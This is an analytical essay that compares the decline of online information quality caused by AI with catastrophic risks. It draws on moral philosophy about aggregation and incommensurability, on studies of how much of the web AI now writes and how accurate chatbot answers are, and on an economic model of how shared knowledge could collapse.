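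Tomlin's case is a serious problem for the general theory, but it makes little difference here. Both the decline of the web and the disaster would kill some people, so the strongest claim on each side is a claim to be saved from death, and the wasted hours don't count on either side.

Parfit's objection is about repeated choices. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a philosophy blog post, quotes his example of a community of just over a million people. We can give one person an extra year of life, about half a million minutes, or give everyone else one extra minute. If we help one person each time until everyone has had a turn, each person gains half a million minutes but misses out on a million, so everyone ends up about a year worse off than if we had always given the single minutes.

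A commenter on the post answers that an act can be right once even if doing it a million times would be wrong. Fifty painkillers in fifty minutes would harm a patient, but that is no reason to refuse the patient one. The reply is that each painkiller changes the effect of the next, while a year of life for one person is worth the same whether or not others have had theirs. Parfit's objection is strongest against a policy that people apply constantly, such as a search company's rule for trading everyone's time against rare serious harms. It is weaker when the choice is between the web and one disaster, because nobody will face that choice a million times.

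Scanlon and Voorhoeve are also asking whom we should help, not which outcome is worse. Someone could believe that five billion lost hours are as bad as 7,100 deaths and still think we owe help first to the people who would die. Tomlin notes that Larry Temkin also applies limited aggregation to outcomes, and that anyone who does so must deny that "worse than" is transitive. Unless we apply it to outcomes, limited aggregation affects which of the two harms we should address first but doesn't determine which is worse.

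### Harms too small to notice

Unlike the loss of an hour, one more unreliable page on the web isn't noticeable. In Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, a thousand torturers each give the same thousand victims a shock too weak to feel, and together the shocks cause eight hours of agony.

McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, compares Parfit's two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a thousand tiny harms that together equal one person's agony. The other is that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do as a group, even if no single shock harms anyone. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore such small effects, but considers Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable.

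McMahan shows that the total amount of pain cannot be the whole explanation. He assumes that each shock is just strong enough to feel, and imagines a thousand people, called Inflictors, who each shock a thousand victims. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people feel a slight annoyance for eight hours. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each torturer, yet the torturers' acts seem far worse. McMahan thinks this is because each torturer knowingly adds to a very great harm that particular people suffer. He thinks it makes no difference whether the rest of that harm comes from other torturers or from insect bites.

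People who publish bad pages are like the Inflictors if their pages take an hour from each of five billion readers and do no other harm. They are more like the torturers if millions of pages all affect the same readers, who eventually can't find out which medicine is safe or whether an election was fair. Search engines make the second case more likely, because most readers depend on the same few search engines. The harm done by one more page therefore depends on how badly the overall decline affects each reader.

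Gradual harm also creates a problem for the person who suffers it. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with a thousand settings above zero. Each step up increases an electric current by too little to feel and earns him $10,000, so he always accepts. At the last setting he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross replies that there must be real differences between settings, which the man could detect by comparing each one with zero instead of with the one before. Similarly, today's search results will look much like last month's, so a fair test would compare them with results from ten years ago.

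### Neither worse nor equal

Someone who can add up hours may still be unable to compare them with lives, or to compare lives with a society's ability to know what is true. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, a word they use in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Some mean that we can rank two things but can't measure how much better one is than the other. Others, such as Joseph Raz, mean that we can't even rank them, because neither is better and they are not equally good.

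Even under the weaker meaning, we may be unable to compare expected harms. Suppose we are sure that the disaster is worse than the decline of the web but cannot say whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. If the decline is fifty times as likely, we don't know which has the larger expected harm.

The usual argument for Raz's stronger meaning relies on small improvements. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, considers a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving where neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the accountant would make accounting better, but many people would still find neither career better. So the two careers were not equal to begin with.

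The same test applies to the two harms. Suppose that neither of these seems worse than the other: a decline in information quality that leaves a country's citizens unable to tell whether their government is lying, and a disaster that kills 50,000 people. If they were exactly equal, one more death would make the disaster the worse of the two, yet most people who could not decide before would still be undecided.

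Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She thinks such things are still comparable, whereas Raz thinks they can't be compared. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists another explanation, John Broome's view that incommensurability is a form of vagueness, along with recent criticism of the small-improvement argument. Perhaps one harm is worse and we can't tell which. People who don't know how long the decline will last should be especially careful, because missing facts may be why they can't decide.

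Norcross also complains that incomparability gives little guidance. Both options are permissible if an act only needs to have no better alternative, but neither is permissible if an act must be at least as good as every alternative. Calling the harms incomparable therefore cannot establish that either preventing the disaster or protecting the web must come first.

### What a partial ranking can still say

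We can rank some outcomes even if we refuse to put them all on one scale. In the table, which adds invented figures to the earlier example, one outcome ranks as worse than another if it is worse in every column.

| Outcome | Deaths | People without reliable information | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild decline of the web | 100,000 | 3 billion | 20 years |
| Bad decline of the web | 600,000 | 5 billion | 50 years |
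| Sudden disaster | 5 million | 10 million | 5 years |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 8 billion | Permanently |

Extinction is worse than the other three outcomes, and the bad decline is worse than the mild one. This settles four of the six pairs without weighing lives against knowledge. The remaining two pairs compare the sudden disaster with each version of the decline. The disaster kills 4.4 million more people than the bad decline, while the bad decline causes about 250 billion more person-years without reliable information. To rank these two outcomes, we would have to decide whether one death is worse than 57,000 people spending a year without reliable information, and few people have a firm opinion about that.

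We can sometimes rank two harms by checking the whole range of reasonable rates for converting one into the other. If five billion people each lose one hour a year, that loss might be equivalent to anywhere from zero to about 14,300 deaths a year, depending on how we add up the hours. Over twenty years, the highest figure is about 285,000, far below the disaster's five million. So if wasted hours were the only damage, even people who disagree about how to add them up could rank the decline below the disaster. The order is open to dispute only if the decline wastes much more time than that or does other damage. Combining ratings into one score requires a single rate, which can hide how much the result depends on that rate.

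### Acting without a ranking

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest that researchers who focus on near-term and long-term AI risks can cooperate while still disagreeing about which matter more. They borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For instance, a rule requiring companies to disclose how they trained and tested their models could help both people who study false answers and people who study dangerous capabilities. The pause letter and the DAIR reply had such an agreement on watermarks, although they agreed on little else.

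Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher make a similar case in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023). They want people to separate judgments about particular risks from the politics of risk, and warn that the quarrel could leave society managing neither set of risks properly. The two harms also share some causes. A company racing its rivals has less time to check whether its model invents facts and whether it would help someone make a weapon.

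A ranking is less necessary when the same remedy addresses both harms, but some remedies address only one. Watermarks would do little to stop an AI system from attacking a power grid, and screening orders for synthetic DNA would not improve the quality of information online. Critics can also object that limited budgets force a ranking whether or not philosophers can justify one.

One reply is that a budget can be split. This often makes sense even for people who rank the harms, because the first part of a budget usually achieves more than the last. In the earlier example, a foundation could prevent 5,000 expected deaths by spending everything on the disaster, or 1,700 by spending everything on the web. Suppose that half the budget would prevent 4,200 expected deaths from the disaster and the other half 1,200 from bad information. Splitting the money would then prevent 5,400, more than either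 option alone. A foundation that thinks the harms are incomparable could also give each a fixed share without claiming that either is worse.

A foundation can split its budget between improving information online and preventing catastrophe without taking a view on which harm is worse overall. Economists might answer that any split implies an exchange rate between the two. If the foundation could have moved its last million dollars from the web to preventing catastrophe and chose not to, it acted as if the hours that money saved people were worth at least as much as the lives it might have saved. But that comparison covers only the last million dollars, not the two harms as a whole.

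Ignoring exchange rates can still waste money. Suppose one foundation could use another million dollars to prevent either 10 deaths in a catastrophe or the loss of 100 million hours to bad information. A second foundation, with different staff and skills, could use the same amount to prevent either 20 deaths or the loss of 50 million hours. If the first moves a million dollars from preventing catastrophes to improving online information, and the second does the reverse, together they prevent 10 more deaths and save 50 million more hours. Both foundations should want that exchange, even if they believe that lives and hours can't be measured on a common scale. They could find such exchanges by agreeing on a working rate, which neither would have to regard as the true value of a life.

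## How far online information has worsened

People measure the decline in online information in four ways that are easy to confuse: how much poor content publishers produce, how much of it readers see, how much they believe, and what they do as a result. These can change independently. For example, a million false pages mislead no one if nobody opens them. A single false answer could do a lot of harm if millions of people ask the question.

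Researchers know most about production, because they can collect pages in bulk, and least about what people do.

### How much of the web AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

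AI detectors look for patterns typical of machine-written text, but they flag some human writing by mistake and miss some AI writing. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share e of the human ones and catches a share s of the AI ones, the true share of AI pages is (f − e) / (s − e). For example, if a detector flags 20% of pages, with e at 2% and s at 80%, the true share is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated e from pages archived before 2022, because language models had written almost none of the public web by then, and s from texts whose origin they knew. They also let both rates vary with language, text length and type of site.

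Other studies report different figures, largely because they count different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language sites as they first appeared in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and listicles with a publication date, 55,400 in total, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

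| Study | What it counts | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; corrected for errors | About 24% (32.8% for English-only pages) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram; uncorrected, about 1% false alarms | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
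| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3; no errors on longer texts in a small test | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks; 1.4% to 1.8% false alarms | About half |

Figures for all pages are lower than figures for new ones because much of the web predates ChatGPT. The gap between the two studies of all pages is harder to explain. Both used Common Crawl and the same main detector, yet Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages, 32.8%, is more than three times Pew's 10%. Detector errors alone are unlikely to account for the gap. If the true share were 32.8%, Pew's detector, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages to flag only 10%. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard material, then discarded any page with fewer than 500 characters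 left, which may explain much of the rest. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the safest reading is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain AI text.

The figure for dated pages covers only the 10% to 15% of pages with a publication date that a program can read, and the Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

Graphite's estimate needs the most care. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* (2026) points out that the firm sells AI-powered help with search rankings, so it benefits from a bleak picture of the web's content. False positives make little difference when the share is near one half, but the estimate covers only new articles, not the whole web. Graphite also found that the share stopped growing in early 2025. This is consistent with the faster rise in the total, because AI may now be spreading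 through other pages, such as company and shop pages.

The growth is concentrated on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many links a site receives from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the lowest, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The share was about 6% on American government and university domains and 29.5% on .com. The detectors don't distinguish a hair salon's AI-written description of its services, which does little harm to society, from a local news site's invented reports, which might do more.

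### Whether the new pages are worse

Both people and machines can write accurate or false text, so Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether months with more AI text scored differently on six measures. They used 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025.

Pages became less varied in meaning. The researchers converted each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar pairs of pages were. On a scale that runs to 1, AI pages scored 0.070 for similarity to one another and human pages scored 0.053. AI pages were therefore about a third more similar, but still mostly differed from one another. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47). Pages also became more cheerful. The researchers found no significant fall in links to outside sources and no significant loss of distinct writing styles.

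They also found no significant link between AI text and factual errors. This is the most reassuring result in this literature, but also one of the least secure. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online each checked the claims from five articles. That is fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months studied, so the test could easily have missed a real change. It also counted a claim as an error only if the checkers found evidence against it, not if they found too little evidence to judge. Because the test compared months, anything else that changed over that period could have hidden an effect or made one appear where there was none.

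### How much of it people see

Readers visit some pages more than others. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on a site. Over the whole period, the top tier held about 4% of pages but accounted for 30% of this hypothetical reader's time. When each tier's AI share is weighted by the time spent there, the reader would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages visited in August 2026, compared with 24% of all pages.

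Readers mostly find articles through search engines, feeds and chatbots. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports another Graphite study, in which people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. If Graphite used the detector from its first study, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-written, the correction above would lower the AI share from 14% to about 10%. Either figure is far below the AI share of new articles. Graphite helps clients rank in search, so this finding also suits its business.

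Video feeds may be worse, because platforms choose what to show next and reward whatever holds attention. Stat Significant cites an estimate by two video production firms, Kapwing and NeoMam Studios, that AI made 21% of YouTube's short videos.

More and more people also read an AI system's answer instead of a web page. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Fewer people use them for news, but the share of respondents who do rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 in the Reuters Institute's annual survey, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Most users don't check what they read. Reeves reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026) that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

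### How accurate AI answers are

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. The BBC led it for the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

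Not all of those 45% of answers were false. The most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a cited page that did not support the assistant's claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. One product also raised the average considerably.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
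| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. They did not rate search results or newspaper articles in the same way, so the test cannot show whether assistants are worse than the alternatives. The products have also changed since mid-2025. The share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's results had already fallen from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one. In February, Markowska (2026) reported in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish research body had repeated the test and got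 similar results to the international study.

By contrast, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The two trends are compatible because NewsGuard builds its prompts around known falsehoods, while the BBC used questions from its audience. Assistants' refusals also fell from 3% to 0.5% in the broadcasters' tests, and a system that attempts every question will answer more of the ones it should have declined.

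Elections are a harder case because the facts are local and recent. Ethan Zuckerman, who co-chaired a conference at McGill University, describes an audit by McGill's Aengus Bridgman of AI answers about the 2026 Quebec election and the referendum on whether Alberta should leave Canada. For Quebec, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a single error-filled website that an amateur had built to practise coding with AI. Zuckerman doesn't say how many answers were wrong, and an answer can be right even if it draws on a bad source. Still, the finding shows that AI answers can bring an obscure website's content to many people who would never have found it through a search engine.

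Zuckerman blames the blocking of AI systems, since about 60% of reputable news organisations ban at least one web crawler, compared with fewer than 10% of misinformation sites. But *Audit des nouvelles par l'IA*, an earlier McGill study by Bridgman and Owen (2026), found that AI models readily covered stories behind paywalls and cited those pages' URLs. Blocking may be only part of the reason, and poor selection among the available sources could be another.

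In May 2026, the startup Forum AI reported results for more than 3,100 questions put to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, including nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with an AI model it had built, so the model's mistakes affect these figures.

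Most of these tests include no comparison with what people would otherwise have read. NPR, the American public radio network, made one with NewsGuard in August 2026 by putting 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claim. Thirty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that someone who switches from search to a chatbot may sometimes be better informed. Dolezal and colleagues mention other likely benefits that they did not measure, such as summaries of complicated documents and translation into languages with little material online.

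Even accurate AI answers can narrow what people learn. Wright and colleagues found that 27 models produced a smaller range of claims than basic web searches. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) cite this result in *Narrowing the Horizon*, their study of how models describe solutions to climate change. They note that some narrowing is welcome, because training that removes false or abusive answers also reduces variety. The loss matters when it removes legitimate views. In their tests, a model trained specially on climate questions kept a broader range of solutions, so developers can probably limit the effect.

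### The supply of human knowledge

AI systems give people fewer reasons to publish the material those systems learn from. The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

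The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall. Many programmers presumably got good answers in private, so this doesn't show that they knew less. But those questions and answers were no longer public, so other people couldn't find them, correct them or use them to train later models.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the site's human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024, and attributed this to AI answers and social media. The foundation had no comparison group like the one for Stack Overflow, so this explanation is less certain. It also warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Losing readers does not immediately reduce the number of articles, and the quality of information depends more on the number and skill of active editors.

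Publishers face a similar problem with money. According to the EBU, the Financial Times reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search engines. Zuckerman reports that the head of NPR put the fall in news organisations' advertising revenue at 80% over twenty years, but most of those years came before ChatGPT. Readers who rely on AI answers may not learn whose work they are using. Bridgman and Owen found that 52% of the answers they tested included a link to a Canadian source, but only 28% named one in the text. When the researchers asked for the outlet's name, models gave it at least 74% of the time, so developers could make their products credit sources more often. These measurements can't show whether a decline in the supply of public knowledge could reinforce itself until the supply collapses, which would require models of future trends.

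### What people believe

The best-known sceptics argue that demand limits the effect of false content more than supply does. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier responded to fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that false content was already plentiful, yet most people saw little of it because a small, very active minority consumed most of it, so additional falsehoods would mostly compete for that minority's attention. They added that propagandists could already make convincing fakes, and that tailoring messages to individuals tends to have small effects.

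Few people used chatbots for news when Simon and Altay first wrote on this subject. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they still judged that generative AI had a limited effect on the 2024 elections. Their judgment agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on 78 election deepfakes.

Their argument is strong against anyone who infers more false beliefs from more pages. It is weaker against errors in AI answers, because someone who asks a chatbot how to vote isn't looking for a falsehood, so low demand for falsehoods won't protect them. Whether the effect of these errors is limited depends on how often the answers are wrong and how often people act on them without checking.

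Disbelieving true reports can also do damage. Suppose someone sees 100 news reports in a week, 95 true and 5 false, and believes 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Adding another 5 false reports would give them 1.5 more false beliefs. If they instead became warier and believed only 55% of the true reports, they would lose nearly 5 true beliefs. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made a similar argument with a simulation in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022). So even people who doubt that misinformation does much harm have reason to worry about information quality, if the flood of AI content makes people doubt reliable sources.

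Trust in news appears to be falling. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents trusted most news, the lowest since 2015, according to Advanced Television. The survey does not show how much AI contributed. In the American survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 83% of respondents agreed that distinct writing styles were disappearing as AI text spread, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this in the web pages themselves. People who rarely used AI were more likely to believe that it was harming the web.

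Some people trust AI too much. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The research also found that 42% would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. An AI assistant's mistake could therefore reduce trust in an accurate newspaper, though people don't always act as they say they would in surveys.

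### What people do

The Alberta referendum shows that exposure to online content is a poor predictor of how people act. Bridgman estimates that about 75% of online traffic on sites such as X supported leaving Canada, but close to 75% of voters chose to stay. He traced many of the pro-independence videos on YouTube to a network of AI-generated channels that had 40 million views and seemed to exist to make money.

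Anyone who judged opinion in Alberta from social media would have been badly wrong, and the sceptics could fairly cite the referendum result. The videos may still have raised the vote for independence by a few points, enough to decide a closer contest, and nobody knows how many viewers could vote in Alberta. The false rumours about Metro Bank and the Southport attack did change people's behaviour, but neither needed AI to spread.

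### Where the evidence is missing

| Measure | What the evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Production | AI wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages, and variety has fallen slightly | A large test of whether those pages contain more errors |
| Exposure | AI text is less common on well-linked sites and in search results, but AI answers often contain errors | Records of what people actually read, and error rates for current AI products beside those of search and journalism |
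| Belief | Trust in news is low, while many people trust AI summaries | Evidence that AI content caused either |
| Action | A few cases in which bad information changed behaviour, and one in which most voters were unmoved | Counts of the deaths, money, votes or hours that bad information costs |

The gap in the last row matters most for ranking the harms. On one way of adding up lost time, losing six minutes a day for twenty years would make the decline of the web as severe as a disaster that kills five million people. None of these studies measured lost time, and a correct AI answer saves some, so it is uncertain whether people are losing or saving time overall. Researchers could test this by having people answer the same practical questions with today's search results, with an AI assistant, and with results reconstructed from 2021 archives, then comparing how long they took and how often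 they were wrong.

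## Whether the damage can be undone

Extinction is permanent, so its comparison with the decline in online information quality depends heavily on whether people can reverse that decline. If they can, the two harms differ in kind, because a society with bad information can still recover. If the decline becomes irreversible past some point, the difference is smaller. At the extreme, the decline would become the permanent stagnation that Bostrom considered comparable to extinction.

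Duration also affects the comparison with smaller disasters. In the earlier invented example, the mild decline kills 100,000 people in twenty years, or 5,000 a year. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to match the disaster that kills five million. Counting only deaths, the decline is therefore the lesser harm if people repair it within decades, but it eventually becomes the greater one if nobody ever does.

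### How shared knowledge could collapse

The most detailed argument for a point of no return is a mathematical model. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from MIT, show how AI advice could help everyone who uses it and still destroy the knowledge they share. The argument runs as follows:

1. Good decisions need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and personal knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, which means that each is worth more to someone who has more of the other.
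2. Learning produces both at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also discovers something that other programmers could use.
3. She does the work for the sake of her own system. The benefit to others doesn't affect how hard she tries.
4. AI advice tailored to her situation replaces the part of learning that she was working for, so she makes less effort and adds less to what everyone knows.
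5. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it. A smaller stock makes learning less worthwhile, and people cut their effort again.

In the equations, each decision requires one estimate of something general and one of something personal. X and Y are the precisions of these estimates (one divided by the variance of the error). G(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X is close enough to be useful. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough.

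- **Value of a decision** = G(X) × G(Y) − e^c / c. Here e is effort, and c, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply the cost of effort rises.
- **Personal knowledge:** Y = P + k·e + A. P is what people know without trying, k is how much their effort adds, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice.
- **Choice of effort:** k × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(c−1). People work until a little more effort costs as much as it gains them. The slope g(Y) gets smaller as Y grows, so a larger A means less effort.
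- **Shared knowledge in the next round:** 1/X′ = 1/(X + N·e) + D. N is how much everyone's effort adds to the shared stock, and D is how fast the world changes.

Collapse requires two conditions. One is that the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond when learning becomes less rewarding, is above 4. At 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. In this model, the elasticity equals 1/(c − 1).

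The figure of 4 comes from the case where very little shared knowledge is left. If the stock halves, the amount people must replace each round falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, so it eventually outpaces the loss, but with an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth and the stock shrinks towards zero.

The other condition is that the AI's advice is accurate enough. Below a certain accuracy, society can either settle at a high level of knowledge or slide towards zero, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Above that accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge slides towards zero from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge does not slide towards zero, but more accurate advice still lowers its long-run level.

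### Why better advice can leave people worse off

The table shows the long-run chance that people's estimates are close enough, calculated from these equations with invented numbers (an elasticity of 5, P = 1, k = 1, N = 12,000 and D = 0.1).

| Accuracy of AI advice (A) | Personal estimate | General estimate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 99% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 96% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 89% | 68% |
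| 0.5 | 78% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Effort reduces welfare very little with these numbers, so the last column is close to overall welfare. Welfare rises at first because the advice helps and little knowledge is lost. It then falls because each further improvement in the advice helps people less than the one before, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more as less of it remains. The high level of knowledge disappears when A reaches about 0.6.

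No individual is making a mistake, because each person does better by taking the AI's advice, whatever the state of shared knowledge. Someone who studied only whether AI improves its users' decisions would find that it does, and would miss the damage to shared knowledge.

### The proposed remedy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator make AI advice less accurate by adding noise to it. The Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, says in its summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) that the policy would start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let the stock of knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. With the numbers in the table, the best cap is about 0.25.

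The moratorium works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that applies without AI, which can be far lower than the level at which the slide begins. With the same invented numbers, if nobody learned anything for 50 rounds, the chance of being right about a general question would fall from 99% to 34%. If the AI advice then stopped, the chance would recover to 98% within eight rounds. Knowledge collapse in this model is therefore much less final than it sounds, provided that society can still do without the advice.

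Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a moratorium of any finite length don't affect their result. Patients who went without good medical advice for ten years would probably think those losses should count. This is a smaller version of the dispute about how much the interests of future generations should outweigh those of people alive now.

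The cap would also be very hard to introduce. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, an appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that no company wants to make its own product worse and that a country leading in AI has little interest in an international limit. Regulators would struggle to define accuracy, since a system can be accurate about some things and not others. Kallel and El Louadi think rules for particular professions are more realistic, because several professions already restrict how people may give advice.

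They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through open repositories, professional bodies and universities. This always raises welfare in the model, and one country can do it alone. But the returns diminish quickly. With the numbers in the table, making everyone's learning ten times as useful to others would only roughly double the accuracy of AI advice at which knowledge collapses, from about 0.6 to 1.2. If AI advice kept improving, it would pass that level too.

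### How strongly people respond

The model contains no data, and nobody has measured the elasticity that determines whether collapse is possible. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most important gap. They expect the elasticity to vary widely, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, and don't abandon their training whenever AI gives a good answer. The Stone Center also expects AI to erode shared knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training. Collapse is more plausible where people learn only to get a task done and nobody checks whether they understood what they did.

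The 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow isn't enough to calculate the missing elasticity, which compares a change in effort with a change in the reward for effort. The study measured only the change in effort. Some programmers may also have moved their reasoning into private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. Others may have used the time they saved to work on harder problems and published what they found. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if this kind of redeployment were systematic.

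Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how people respond to AI assistants by comparing teams or firms that receive them at different times. Researchers would track public contributions, such as documentation and shared solutions, and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this would measure the short-run response, whereas collapse depends on habits and institutions that change over many years.

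The elasticity required for collapse also depends on how closely public contributions track private effort. In the basic model, halving effort halves what people add to shared knowledge. In an extension that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, contributions can fall more slowly than effort. If they vary with the square root of effort, collapse requires an elasticity above 8 instead of 4. Programmers who publish the few insights that matter most might fit this version better.

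Kallel and El Louadi also propose a test of the model that does not follow from its equations. They expect AI advice to get worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined, because AI systems draw on that knowledge. This is plausible, but in the original equations the accuracy of the advice stays fixed however little people know, and the advice becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. Steady AI performance would therefore count against their version of the feedback but not against the original model.

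### Whether AI can add to knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI never discovers anything general. Kallel and El Louadi object that it already does, citing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted protein structures scientists everywhere can now use. AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's quick fix into documentation that others can follow. More knowledge could then reach the public even if people made less effort.

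Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In another extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in every round. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it, because the extra discoveries don't restore people's reasons to learn. They say AI adds to knowledge best in areas such as games and formal proofs, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

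The weak point of this extension is its assumption that AI makes discoveries at a fixed rate while its advice improves without limit. The same technical progress is likely to improve both. Kallel and El Louadi sketch a version in which discoveries grow with accuracy, and in that version the long-run stock of knowledge can rise. Which version is closer to the truth probably depends on the field. AI can add a lot to mathematics, because a program can check a proof, but it can't find out what happened at a town council meeting that nobody attended or recorded. General discoveries in science therefore offer little reassurance about the supply of local news.

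### Older experts

Everyone in the model belongs to a single generation, which makes its decisions and is then replaced by the next. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out the people most likely to prevent a collapse. In every human population that anthropologists have studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and much of their work supports younger relatives. Robbins thinks older experts play a similar part in a profession, passing on and correcting knowledge because others depend on it, and that AI advice doesn't remove this motive.

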